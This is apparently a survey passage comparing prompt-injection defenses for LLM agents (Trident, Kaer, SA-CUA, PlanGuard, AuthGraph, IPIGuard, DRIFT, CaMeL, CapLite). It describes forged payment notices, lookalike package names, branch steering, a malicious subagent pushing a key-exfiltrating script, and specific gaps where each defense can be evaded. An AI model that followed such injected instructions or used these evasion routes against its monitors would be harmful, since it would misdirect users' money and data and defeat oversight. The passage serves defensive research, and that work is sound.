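The first argument against model judges is that an injection can mislead the judge as well as the planner, which Xiang and colleagues also acknowledge. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that company policy or an earlier agreement had authorized the assistant to act, and in the other it made no such claim. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.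 In a separate test on an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, but attacks that an automated search adapted to the context succeeded 96.7 percent of the time.

Some evidence also favors model judges. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 320 attacks on vague requests such as "pay my latest electricity bill". In one attack, a note in the bill asks the agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. A filter that approves tools by name misses this second payment. ARGUS records what influenced each action and has a model label passages as benign or anomalous. Before an action runs, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone justify it and whether it stays within limits drawn from the user's request. This reduced attack success from 28.8 to 3.8 percent, with 87.5 percent utility in runs without attacks.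 Weng and colleagues report that ARGUS also withstood an attacker who knew its whole design.

The two sets of results differ partly because the judges had different information. Meta's detectors saw a single email and nothing about the user's request, so they could hardly have known what the user had authorized. ARGUS compares each action with the request and the other evidence. But its models read the attacker's text directly, which Xiang and colleagues advise against. Its designers also built the benchmark. Wang and colleagues surveyed defenses available in early 2026 and ran their own tests on context-dependent tasks. They found that these defenses often could not tell legitimate influence from manipulation.

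A judge that sees only structured changes should be harder to manipulate, but it also has less evidence. In the Acme example, it would see the recipient change from 4417 to 9082, with the stated reason that the supplier had changed banks. The change is relevant to the task, and nothing in its form shows that it is false. Even if the judge knew that the new number came from an email, it couldn't tell whether the number was genuine. To find out, someone would have to check a record that the attacker can't edit, or phone Acme.

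## Limiting what untrusted content can tell the planner

A planner can revise its plan without reading untrusted text if it receives only short answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no to whether an email contains an invoice. Trident builds a whole agent around such answers and limits how much they can reveal. The answers can still be false, so the agent's safety also depends on what its policy lets the planner do with them.

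### Trident's three models and its monitor

Trident divides the work among three language models, and a monitor checks everything they produce.

- The planner chooses the actions. Its context holds the user's request, the tool definitions, its own earlier proposals, the monitor's replies and the remaining budgets.
- A quarantined model answers the planner's questions about untrusted content, starting each one with a fresh context.
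- A policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the administrator's standing rules and the tool definitions. It finishes before the agent reads any untrusted content, and it never sees the planner's proposals or the tools' results.

When a tool returns an email, the monitor stores the text and gives the planner a sealed handle, a name such as `h0` that stands for the text. The planner can pass the handle to a tool or ask a quarantined model a question about the text. Each question specifies whether the answer is a control field or a payload field. A control field has a finite list of allowed answers, and the planner sees which one the quarantined model chose. A payload field can hold anything, such as an amount, an address or a drafted reply, so the planner receives it as another sealed handle. Even an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can only pick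 from the listed answers or change the contents of a handle.

FIDES similarly uses hidden variables and typed answers, but it does not keep a running total of the information its planner has received.

### Policies with blanks to fill in

In the earlier example, where Jane forwarded the caterer's email, the agent learns whom to pay only during the task, so permission to pay must also be granted then. Progent has a model revise the policy, while Trident uses policy templates, which are rules with a blank.

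The administrator might write a template that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to account θ, provided that θ comes from a vendor record on file. The policy model can select this template for the task and lower the cap, but it can't raise the cap or write a new template. When the agent looks up the caterer, the monitor sets θ to the account number in the vendor record. If there are three vendors on file, the email can influence which one the agent pays, but it can't supply a new account.

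The templates sit inside three layers of policy. The root policy, which the administrator writes, applies to every call the agent makes. The task ceiling narrows it to what this request could need, and the task policy lists what the agent may do at the moment. Before the task starts, the monitor checks that

A(P₀) ⊆ A(P_ceiling) ⊆ A(P_root)

where P₀ is the first task policy and A(P) is again the set of calls a policy allows. It also checks that every permitted way of filling in a template stays within the ceiling. The policies can count calls and restrict their order, which stops an agent from making several payments that are each under the cap but exceed it together.

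These rules block both of the attacker's additions to the caterer's email. The new bank details don't come from a vendor record, and the outside address for the attendee list belongs to neither Jane nor a vendor on file. Both calls violate the root policy, so the monitor denies them without prompting anyone. If a call satisfies the root policy but not the rules for the task, the monitor normally prompts the user. It does not request a new rule from the policy model, because the planner could then influence the policy through its requests.

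A similar template would protect the Acme payment. The monitor would take account 4417 from the supplier record, regardless of the account given in the forged notice. Someone would have to keep that record current, as with an operator's list of payees. The amount has less protection because no trusted record contains it, so an attacker who can alter the invoice can raise the amount up to the cap.

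### How Trident charges for answers

The administrator gives each task two budgets, measured in bits. The influence budget, β, covers answers about untrusted content. The feedback budget, σ, covers reports of whether a question or a tool call succeeded, since an attacker may be able to cause a failure. An answer with N allowed values uses log₂ N bits.

| Question | Planner receives | Charge to β |
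|---|---|---|
| Is this true? | Yes or no | 1 |
| Which of k categories? | One category | log₂ k |
| Which of n candidates, if any? | One candidate or none | log₂ (n + 1) |
| How many, up to N? | A number from 0 to N | log₂ (N + 1) |
| Extract a value or write a text | A sealed handle | 0 |

For the caterer's email, the planner sends a form with four questions. Whether the email contains an invoice uses 1 bit of the influence budget, and which of the three vendors on file sent it uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The amount and a drafted reply come back sealed, so they use none. The form therefore uses about 2.58 bits. The planner also receives a report on whether the form succeeded and, later, one on whether the payment went through. Each report uses 1 bit of the feedback budget, so the total across both budgets is about 4.58 bits.

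The amount deducted from the budget depends on the possible answers, so a "no" uses as much as a "yes". The monitor reserves this amount before doing anything that depends on hidden data, and refuses the action if the budget is too small. A report uses none of the budget if hidden data could not affect it, as when the agent first opens Jane's email.

### The bound and how loose it is

*Trident* proves a limit on how many different courses an attacker can make a run take. The observable trace of a run consists of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that the agent made, without the contents of sealed handles. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's approval decisions stay the same, the attacker can select among at most

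2^(β+σ)

observable traces. The proof treats the run as a tree that branches at every charged reply. Suppose r bits remain and the next reply costs c. That reply has at most 2ᶜ possible values, and by the same argument at most 2^(r−c) endings follow each one, so there are at most 2ʳ endings in all. When both budgets are zero, only one trace is possible, and the attacker has no more influence over the plan than with an isolated planner.

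With β = 3 and σ = 2, the bound for the invoice form is 2⁵ = 32 traces. The charges used allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations of answers and reports. The tree in *Trident* for this run has only 10 endings. That fits one ending if the form fails, three if the email has no invoice, and six if it has one, since the payment to each of the three vendors can succeed or fail.

The gap is much wider in real tasks. On the ReplanInject benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Budgets of that size would allow between 2²⁴ (about 17 million) and 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) traces, and half of all runs would need larger budgets. Setting each budget at the 95th percentile of successful runs without attacks gives 39 to 88 bits of influence and 10 to 23 bits of feedback, which allows at least 2⁴⁹ traces (more than 500 trillion).

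Most of those traces are probably out of the attacker's reach or harmless. The planner chooses the questions, and many of the bits it receives have little to do with the attack. One example is a run of the earlier task with offers from two suppliers, Harbor and Meadow, in which Harbor's offer contains the attacker's account number.

| Planner's action | What the planner learns | Influence bits |
|---|---|---|
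| Read both offers | Nothing, since the texts stay sealed | 0 |
| Ask whether Harbor can meet the deadline | Yes | 1.0 |
| Ask whether Meadow can meet the deadline | No | 1.0 |
| List recent transactions | The accounts, amounts and dates of six payments | 0 |
| Ask which payment went to Harbor | Transaction 3 | 2.8 |
| Pay the account used in that transaction | Success, and the number of records in the reply | 6.0 |

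The run used 10.8 bits of influence and 4 bits of feedback. More than half of the influence total came from the number of records in the reply to the payment, which arrived after the agent had paid. The attacker's note could have changed the answer about Harbor's delivery date, but no answer could contain the note's account number. Trident paid the genuine supplier in all three runs of this task.

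Each answer about delivery carried only 1 bit, yet these answers decided who got the money. A supplier could win the order by falsely promising to deliver on time, without injecting any instruction. *Trident* acknowledges that one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits that action, which is the branch steering described earlier. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, such attacks succeeded 87.8 percent of the time against CaMeL-NOVA and 90.5 percent of the time against an ordinary agent. Counting bits therefore measures how many options an attacker has, but indicates little about how harmful the worst one is.

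The bound also doesn't cover the contents of the handles. Two runs that send emails with entirely different text can have the same trace, so an attacker can rewrite a sealed message without using any of the budget.

It also does not limit what the agent discloses. For example, if the agent accepts a meeting invitation, the sender learns that the user is free. *Trident* leaves this to future work, but *L3M* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to secrets. There, a component that can read private data may choose from a menu of N options written by a component that works in public. Its choice reveals at most log₂ N bits, or one byte for a menu of 256, however much private data it has read.

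### What the proofs assume

*Trident* proves two guarantees, the bound on traces and a second one called authority confinement. Under authority confinement, every call the agent makes satisfies the root policy, and new permissions appear only when the user confirms them. The researchers checked both proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Neither guarantee requires any of the language models to behave well, but they do require the following:

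- Every tool call passes through the monitor, and each model receives only its own context. The planner can't learn anything from timing or from the monitor's private records.
- Each tool accurately declares everything it reads and changes. Sources that the administrator calls trusted contain nothing an attacker wrote.
- The monitor passes labels on correctly and treats anything of unknown origin as untrusted. This includes data that the agent wrote during earlier tasks, so poisoned text can't return later as a trusted record.
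- The root policy stays fixed, the solver that compares policies is sound, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
- Actions run one at a time, and every tool call that the monitor allows finishes successfully.

The tool declarations look like the hardest condition to meet outside a company with a fixed set of tools, since third parties write many of the tools that people install. The last assumption also rules out tool failures, which happen in practice. Because the bound holds the user's decisions fixed, it doesn't cover an attacker who persuades the user to approve something.

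The Lean proofs concern a formal model of the monitor. The researchers separately verified only some routines of the Python program that implements it, including those that enforce policies and keep the budgets.

### What stopped the attacks in the tests

The budgets did not contribute to Trident's main results because the researchers set them so high that they never ran out. *Trident* attributes the protection to sealing, the policy and the user's review.

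They estimated the effect of tighter budgets by replaying the recorded runs. They counted a run as a failure if it exceeded the limit, and an attack as stopped if the run exceeded the limit before the attacker's call. With GPT-4.1, limiting each budget to 32 bits reduced attack success from 4.1 to 3.1 percent and utility under attack from 54.2 to 49.0 percent. With the other three models, attack success fell to between 0.5 and 1.8 percent, and utility fell by 8 to 15 points. The 95th-percentile budgets lowered utility by only 1 to 5 points, but they also lowered attack success by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. The actual effects could differ, because a planner shown its remaining budget might have asked fewer questions.

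The evidence for sealing is more direct. The researchers searched everything the planners had received for pieces of the injected text, which averaged 428 characters on ReplanInject. The planners in the undefended agent and Progent typically received 376 to 400 of those characters. No Trident planner received a piece longer than 46 characters, and every piece of 24 or more that did reach one also appeared in a run without an attack or in the planner's own proposals.

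Attacks designed for Trident did somewhat better than the benchmark's standard ones. All of these tests used GPT-4.1, with every approval request granted. AgentVigil, an automated search tuned separately against each defense, succeeded 80.0 percent of the time against the undefended agent, 29.3 percent against Progent and 6.3 percent against Trident. The strongest attack on Trident presented the attacker's value as a correction to the action the user had asked for. It succeeded 10.0 percent of the time against Trident and 42.6 percent against Progent. Every successful attack on Trident in these tests required approval of a request that showed the attacker's call. AgentVigil had no access to the defenses' internals, so a search with that access might find better attacks.

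Hiding the text seems to have directly caused few of Trident's failures. The researchers read the logs of 48 failed runs and found only one that had needed text the planner couldn't see. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18, the quarantined model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped early. The planner might have avoided some of its wrong choices if it could have read the email. Each ReplanInject run cost $0.10 to $0.24, and with GPT-4.1, Trident cost 3.8 times as much as Progent.

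The design also extends to several cooperating agents, which share one monitor and one pair of budgets. In a single test, agents' reports to their coordinator contained injected text in 1 of 90 attacked runs, compared with 17 of 90 without Trident. In that one run, the matching text was booking dates that the user had supplied.

### Kaer: failure reports from a fixed list

When part of a plan fails, the planner needs the reason, and the only component that can supply it may be malicious. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in systems where a planner assigns subtasks to several agents. The attacker controls one of those agents, and so has more power than an attacker who can only send an email. In the paper's example, a malicious coding agent reports that it lacks some data and tells the planner to run a script to get it, but the script sends API keys to an outside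 address.

In Kaer, a failed agent reports to the planner by choosing from 12 conditions, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted", rather than explaining the failure in words. It may choose several at once, so each report carries at most 12 bits, in Trident's terms. Kaer limits how many failures per task the planner may repair, but it has no budget in bits.

It also limits the repairs. The planner can rerun a subtask, rewrite its instructions, change its permissions, change which outputs feed into it, or give it to another agent. It can also add or remove subtasks, but finished subtasks stay as they are. Software then checks that each agent in the revised plan uses only permissions that it offers and that the task allows, and that each output goes only to agents permitted to receive it. The user must authorize any permission beyond the task's original ones.

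Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on a new benchmark, Cintra, with 14 tasks that need replanning and 14 attacker goals. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no defense, and with ControlValve, which fixes in advance the permitted order of agents and the rules for their instructions. They also tested a version of Kaer whose agents explain failures in free text. Each setup had 70 clean runs and 820 attacked runs.

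| System | GPT-5.6-sol: utility | GPT-5.6-sol: attack success | GPT-5.6-terra: utility | GPT-5.6-terra: attack success | DeepSeek-v4-pro: utility | DeepSeek-v4-pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 52.2% | 84.3% | 49.9% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 30.2% | 34.3% | 19.6% | 54.3% | 21.3% |
| Kaer, free-text reports | 74.3% | 24.3% | 60.0% | 23.7% | 51.4% | 27.7% |
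| Kaer | 64.3% | 7.7% | 65.7% | 12.0% | 41.4% | 20.1% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in their failure reports, so comparing them isolates the effect of the fixed list. The list reduced attack success with all three models, by a factor of three with GPT-5.6-sol but only modestly with DeepSeek-v4-pro. It lowered utility by 10 points with two of the models. Kaer solved the same eight tasks with both GPT models. Most of the other tasks required a fact that the list can't express, such as where the missing data is.

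A false report can still help the attacker. With GPT-5.6-sol, a malicious agent that falsely claimed to lack a capability got its subtask moved to the attacker's preferred agent 23 percent of the time. Mallick and colleagues also describe, but did not test, an attack in which a malicious agent keeps reporting missing inputs so that the planner gives it more of the other agents' outputs. The agent could obtain only outputs that the policy lets it receive.

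Most of the remaining attacks did not use failure reports. The malicious agent reported success and either put an instruction in its output, which Kaer passed to the next agent as free text, or skipped the work. Mallick and colleagues also tested an extension in which a model checks each output reported as successful. If the model rejects an output, the planner still receives only conditions from the list. When the malicious agent always claimed success, this check reduced the attack success rate from about 13 percent to 3.2 percent with both GPT models.

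### Checking a value before the planner may use it

A restricted format can't tell a true value from a false one of the same type. A lookalike email address is a valid address, and account 9082 is a valid account number. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, therefore require evidence from elsewhere before a value reaches the planner. Their system, SA-CUA, is for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner sees a screenshot in which everything is black except areas that software has classed as trusted. It can ask a quarantined model about the rest, but the answers come back as hidden variables. To read a variable or use it in an action with consequences, the planner has to have it endorsed:

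1. A component that has not seen the value works out what it should be, using only trusted sources.
2. Ordinary code compares the two after putting them in a standard form.
3. If they match, the value becomes trusted and the planner can see it. Otherwise it stays hidden.

The attacker can make this check fail but can't make it accept a value of their choice, as long as the trusted sources are sound. The right source depends on the value. A colleague's address can come from the user's contact book, and a software package's name can come from an archive that only trusted maintainers can edit. In one run, the user asked the agent to install a text-editor plugin recommended in a Reddit thread. The link in the thread gave the owner's name as `tpepe` instead of `tpope`. The link conflicted with the model's knowledge, a GitHub search confirmed the correct name, and the agent installed the genuine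 plugin.

The researchers tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value the user needs, and on 65 in which the attacker presents a harmful action as a necessary first step. They compared it with an undefended agent and with CaMeL-CUA, their adaptation of the screen-based version of CaMeL. The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counts as successful if it works in any of three runs, and completion is the average over all three.

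| System | False value: attack success | False value: tasks completed | Harmful step: attack success | Harmful step: tasks completed | Ordinary web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 43.6% | 53.4% | 46.2% | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 9.1% |
| SA-CUA | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA kept most of the undefended agent's performance on the attacked tasks but lost almost half of it on ordinary web tasks. The attacked tasks suit it better because Seip and colleagues built the false-value set so that a trusted source always contains the correct value. They also screened out requests that were too vague to check. When a user asked the agent to install whatever a thread discussed, SA-CUA rejected the request, and they substituted a more specific version.

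Endorsement itself may have stopped only a few of the attacks. In a further test, the researchers removed it, showed the quarantined model's answers to the planner, and allowed clicks on hidden areas. Attacks with false values then succeeded in three of 78 tasks (3.8 percent). As with Trident, most of the protection seems to have come from keeping the attacker's text away from the planner. The researchers ran each task only once, and the answers still had to be of a fixed type.

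The method also depends on the sources it trusts. Seip and colleagues use GitHub to confirm which repository the user wants, because the agent could not complete those tasks otherwise. But anyone can publish on GitHub. A false entry in the contact book would also pass the check.

Some values have no independent source. In one of the ordinary web tasks, the user asks the agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market, whose correct account number appears only on a page that others can edit. SA-CUA can't complete the payment, while the undefended agent can. This kind of check would catch the forged Acme notice because the user already has a supplier record to compare it with. It could not approve a first payment to a supplier whose account number appears only on the invoice.

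## Checking actions against the user's request instead of the agent's plan

An attacker who can plant emails and web pages usually can't edit the user's request, so several defenses use the request to decide which tool calls to allow. The agent can then change its plan after reading untrusted content, because the plan doesn't determine which calls are allowed. But these defenses have to turn a short request into rules for specific calls. Most use a model for this, and the model can write bad rules even when there is no attack.

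### PlanGuard: a clean plan as a reference

*PlanFlip* used a planner that had not seen the injected text to measure how far a whole plan had strayed. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use a clean planner to judge individual calls. The agent works as usual and reads everything. A second, isolated planner P receives only the user's instruction I and the tool definitions T, and writes a reference set of actions:

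S_ref = P(I, T)

Each action is a tool with its arguments. Before any of the agent's calls runs, PlanGuard compares it with this set. The first stage is ordinary code:

- If the call exactly matches an action in the set, it runs.
- If the tool appears nowhere in the set, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool appears but the arguments differ, the call goes to the second stage.

In the second stage, a model decides whether the difference is harmless. It reads the instruction, the reference set, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning. This stage exists because two models rarely write arguments identically; the planner may write `last_week` where the agent writes `lastweek`.

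Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in every role. They told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool result, so that the model's own resistance to injections would not hide the effect of the defense.

| Setup | Attack success, direct harm | Attack success, data theft | False alarms, direct harm | False alarms, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
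| No defense | 56.9% | 88.7% | – | – |
| First stage only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Both stages | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

The success rate across both kinds of attack fell from 72.8 percent to zero, with false alarms in 1.49 percent of harmless cases. The first stage, which checks tool names, stopped every attack on its own, so these results mainly support that check. InjecAgent has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers' goals, so the second stage probably had few malicious arguments to check.

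The second stage is the weaker one. It reads the agent's reasoning, which comes from a model that has read the attacker's text. Gong and Deng themselves criticize other defenses for relying on a compromised model's account of its intentions. They argue that an attacker would struggle to get a prompt to the verifier inside a tool argument, because tools reject malformed dates and IDs. However, an email body can hold any text, and they did not test such attacks.

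The reference also can't contain a value that the planner can't know. Gong and Deng acknowledge that for a request like "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment belongs to the task but not who should receive it. In the Acme example, the agent's transfer to 9082 would use the expected tool, but the verifier would have no account number to compare 9082 with.

### AuthGraph: where each value should come from

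Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, propose a reference that gives the proper source of each value when the value is unknown. Their system, AuthGraph, builds two graphs. A planner writes one of them, the authorization graph, from the user's request and the tool catalog. This graph lists the expected calls and, for each sensitive argument, a permitted source, such as the user's own words or the output of a particular tool.

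The second graph records what the agent did. The model that builds it reads the whole run, including the attacker's text, and Wang and colleagues accept that an injection may distort the graph. The checker therefore takes only the sequence of tool calls from the graph and looks up values in the raw tool results.

In one AuthGraph example, a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. An attacker has edited a hotel listing to recommend flight code EVIL-123 and a "verification" web page. The authorization graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search, which returned only FL-456 and FL-789. AuthGraph therefore rejects the booking for EVIL-123, even though the booking tool is in the plan. It also rejects the visit to the attacker's page.

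The checker has three layers. Code blocks any unauthorized tool once the expected steps are finished. Before that point, a model decides whether an unexpected call is a reasonable extra step. The last layer checks the arguments by searching for the value in the permitted source. If the search fails, a model checks the value instead.

| Benchmark and agent's model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, AuthGraph | Utility, no defense | Utility, AuthGraph |
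|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% | 1% | 79% | 76% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 1% | 73% | 69% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% | 2% | 53% | 51% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 2% | 50% | 37% |

Wang and colleagues do not report how often AuthGraph blocks legitimate calls. The loss of utility, which ranges from 2 to 13 points, is only a rough substitute because an agent can sometimes finish a task after a blocked call.

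On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, removing the argument check raised attack success from 1 to 18 percent. But the check's published instructions let the model reject a value only if it can quote a sentence from the permitted source that orders the agent to use that value. The forged Acme notice contains no such order, only a false statement about a bank account. Applied literally, the rule would even allow EVIL-123, because the flight search results contain no instructions.

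### AuthGraph's independence claim and its replanning step

Wang and colleagues describe a property they call clean context isolation. If the planner's input contains no data from the run, the authorization graph is "information-theoretically independent of any injected content". As with any isolated planner, this holds if the tool catalog is trustworthy.

AuthGraph does not always meet the condition. If the user asks the agent to check the inbox and reply to urgent emails, the planner marks a step for replanning and lists the tools W that the rest of the plan may use. When the run reaches that step, the planner reads the actual tool result o and writes an additional graph:

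G′ = P(g, o, W)

where g is again the user's request. G′ depends on o, so the independence property no longer covers it. Part of the protection survives, because the planner chose W before reading anything and code verifies that every tool in G′ belongs to W. An injected email therefore can't add a password change to a task that needs only email tools.

The attacker can still influence which of the permitted tools appear in G′, their order, and which sources their arguments may come from. The planner is instructed to write strict source rules, but the check that Wang and colleagues describe for G′ covers only tool names. If an injection causes the planner to allow a recipient from any source, AuthGraph skips the check on that recipient. In the Acme example, a planner that waits for the invoice before writing the payment step would have to put the transfer tool in W. It could then read the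 forged notice and accept 9082. The ablation tests remove each layer of the checker in turn but never switch off replanning, so they don't show how much replanning adds to the risk.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that some of the resulting harm isn't a violation. In one of their cases, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository, using her details from a certain folder. An attacker has altered a file there to include an instruction to invite `trustme@gmail.com`. The tools and the sources of the arguments are the same as in an honest run, so AuthGraph can't tell the two runs apart. In their view, the user chose to trust the file.

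That argument is hard to accept for this example, since the user asked for Alice, not whoever the file might name. About 40 percent of the AgentDyn tasks delegate trust in this way, and Wang and colleagues used the argument to exclude two successful attacks from a set of 60 samples. If the reported 2 percent comes from the same samples, including those two would more than double it.

### IPIGuard and DRIFT: clean plans that a model fills in later

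PlanGuard and AuthGraph both assume that a planner the attacker can't reach will write a sound reference. Two earlier defenses rely on the same assumption about the agent's main plan.

In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a planner writes a graph of all the tool calls before any tool runs. An arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first's result. The planner leaves unknown arguments blank, and the agent's model fills them in as results arrive. The agent may add calls that only read information, but none that change anything.

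This leaves data-flow attacks, such as an injection that persuades the model to fill a payment's blank recipient field with the attacker's account. IPIGuard tries to prevent them by having the model turn any instruction it finds in a tool result into a separate new call. The system doesn't run this call but returns a fake success message. The model should then treat the instruction as done and fill in the real payment correctly.

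The decoy works well in An and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o-mini. IPIGuard reduced the average attack success rate across four kinds of attack from 13.16 to 0.69 percent, with almost no loss of utility. Against the strongest of the four, the rate was 0.64 percent with the decoy and 4.77 percent without it. But the decoy depends on the model using it as intended, and no code checks the recipient the model finally writes.

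The AgentDyn tests also included DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its planner uses only the user's request to write a list of expected tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. When the agent departs from the list, DRIFT automatically accepts calls that only read data, but a reviewing model must approve any call that changes data or contacts someone. DRIFT adds the calls this model approves to the plan.

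| DRIFT components, GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that a model can extend | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Extendable plan, with instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Letting a model extend the plan recovered most of the lost utility but more than doubled the attack success rate. Removing instructions from tool results lowered the rate again, so DRIFT's final rate depends partly on a model's ability to detect injections.

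### Whether a clean planner writes a safe plan

In *CapLite* (November 2026), Xu, Liu and Nakayama tested what happens when weaker models write these plans and policies. They used 15 open-weight models. Thirteen have 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, small enough that people might run them on their own machines, and the other two have 32 and 35 billion. Each defense used the same model in all of its roles and was tested on 929 attacked AgentDojo runs per model, or 13,935 in total. They call a model's output a security artifact if the enforcing code allows whatever the output contains.

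| Defense | Security artifact | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,322 | 16.7% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Policy | 676 | 4.9% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | Graph of calls | 435 | 3.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Expected calls and checklist | 214 | 1.5% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | Program | 20 | 0.1% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
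| CapLite | None | 0 | 0.0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Xu and colleagues distinguish artifacts that decide what is allowed from artifacts that decide what runs. Progent's policies, IPIGuard's graphs and DRIFT's constraints decide what is allowed, so an error in them can let an attack through. If a model writes a policy that permits payments to anyone, the code also permits a payment to the attacker. Progent admitted attacks on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. On the four models where DRIFT admitted none, it completed fewer than 10 percent of the attacked tasks. Progent's policies also blocked legitimate actions, lowering utility without an attack from 59.4 to 43.8 percent.

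CaMeL's programs determine what runs, and their errors usually fail closed. A program with a syntax error does nothing, so the task fails but the attacker gains nothing. On eight models, CaMeL ended up without a runnable program in more than 15 percent of runs. On Granite-4.2-8B, this happened in 68 percent of runs because the model returned no code. CaMeL allows up to ten repair attempts, which partly explains its high token use.

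The contrast between the two groups isn't entirely due to the kind of artifact, because CaMeL's hand-written security policies can also stop a program that runs perfectly but does something harmful. Testing CaMeL with those policies switched off would have separated the two effects.

These counts don't measure planner poisoning. All the attacks were in tool results, and the planners in IPIGuard, DRIFT and CaMeL write their first plans before any tool runs. An attack could succeed because the clean plan was too permissive, because the model later filled a blank with the attacker's value, or because the system accepted a change after reading the injection. Progent's figure combines results from its first policies with results from updates written after the model had read tool results. Xu and colleagues don't break down the successes by cause. Their results do show that keeping the attacker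 away from the planner isn't enough when the planner is a small model.

IPIGuard may work better with stronger planners. In its designers' tests with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the success rate of the same attack by about 98 percent, compared with 81 percent here. An and colleagues say their method needs a model that plans reasonably well, and some of these models don't. On Llama-3.1-8B, 71 attacks succeeded with IPIGuard, compared with 33 against the undefended agent.

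Within the range tested, though, larger models were no safer. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0 percent on the smallest model to 14.2 percent on the largest. Much of this increase comes from the agents, because the larger models also followed more injections when undefended. With Progent, 44 percent as many attacks succeeded as without it on the smallest model, and 47 percent as many on the largest, so its policies did not improve with model size.

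### CapLite: writes fixed early and values from the request

In CapLite, the defense Xu and colleagues propose, a model still plans but no longer authorizes actions. CapLite derives its authorization rules from the tools' names, descriptions and argument formats, which it trusts. It treats a tool as read-only if its name and description both begin with verbs such as "get" or "search", and as a write if either contains a verb such as "send" or "pay". It denies any tool that fits neither group. CapLite classifies a write's arguments as authority arguments if they determine whom or what the write affects, such as recipients, amounts and file IDs.

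A run has four main stages:

1. The planner reads the request and the tool documentation and commits to a list of calls, leaving blanks for values it has to look up. No later component can add, remove or reorder the writes.
2. A reader looks up information, using up to ten read-only calls. It may adapt to what it finds, but it can't open a web address that the request doesn't state.
3. A model fills each blank by choosing from values that code has extracted from the tool results. For an authority argument, the choices include only values that also appear in the request. Another model writes free text, such as the body of an email.
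4. Before each write, code checks that every authority argument exactly equals a value in the request. An amount of 1 does not pass because the request mentions 100.

Let G(q) be the set of values stated in the request q. It contains addresses, account numbers, quoted strings and numbers, along with every phrase of up to eight tokens. CapLite then guarantees two things, whatever the models do:

- The writes that run are the first k of the writes the planner committed to, in the same order, for some k.
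- Every authority argument in those writes is in G(q), or the user has confirmed it.

For the Acme request, the planner would commit to a transfer without having the account number. The user hadn't typed one, so no value from the tool results would qualify, and CapLite would ask the user to confirm an account number. The forged notice could succeed only if the user confirmed 9082.

None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, nor did any of the 7,432 in a second test that named the tools the attacker wanted. In another test, injections told agents to fetch an attacker's web address, which can leak data even though fetching is a read-only call. IPIGuard let through 69 of 168 such attempts, which contradicts An and colleagues' argument that extra read-only calls are safe. CapLite let none through because it treats web addresses as authority arguments.

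Xu and colleagues tried a looser rule than exact matching. It accepted the ID of any record whose name matched a phrase in the request, so the user could refer to a file by name. Attackers exploited the rule in 23 of 103 attempts by planting a record with a matching name. The rule changed utility by no more than about 3 points in either direction, so the researchers left it out.

Other tests on eight of the models removed CapLite's two main restrictions one at a time. Without the final check on values, 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4 percent) succeeded. When the planner could add writes after reading tool results, 53 (0.7 percent) succeeded, because the attacker's goal sometimes needed only values that the user had mentioned. Both rates are low, but neither restriction is enough by itself.

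### CapLite's costs and gaps

CapLite completed only 29.0 percent of attacked tasks, compared with 27.2 percent for CaMeL and 50.2 percent for the undefended agent. In 43 percent of its failures without an attack, the planner had committed to the wrong writes or left some out. In another 38 percent, nothing stopped the run but the task still failed. Requests for confirmation, which went unanswered in the test, were the main cause of only 8 percent. A stronger model could therefore complete considerably more tasks, although CapLite's plans can't repeat a step for each item in a list or branch on what the agent finds.

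CapLite does not stop an attacker from influencing the text of a message, so the email confirming the Acme payment could contain a phishing link. It also does not protect the agent's final answer. In one Travel run, a planted hotel review contained an instruction to include a certain sentence in the answer, and CapLite repeated it. The attack success figures exclude that goal because it involves no tool call.

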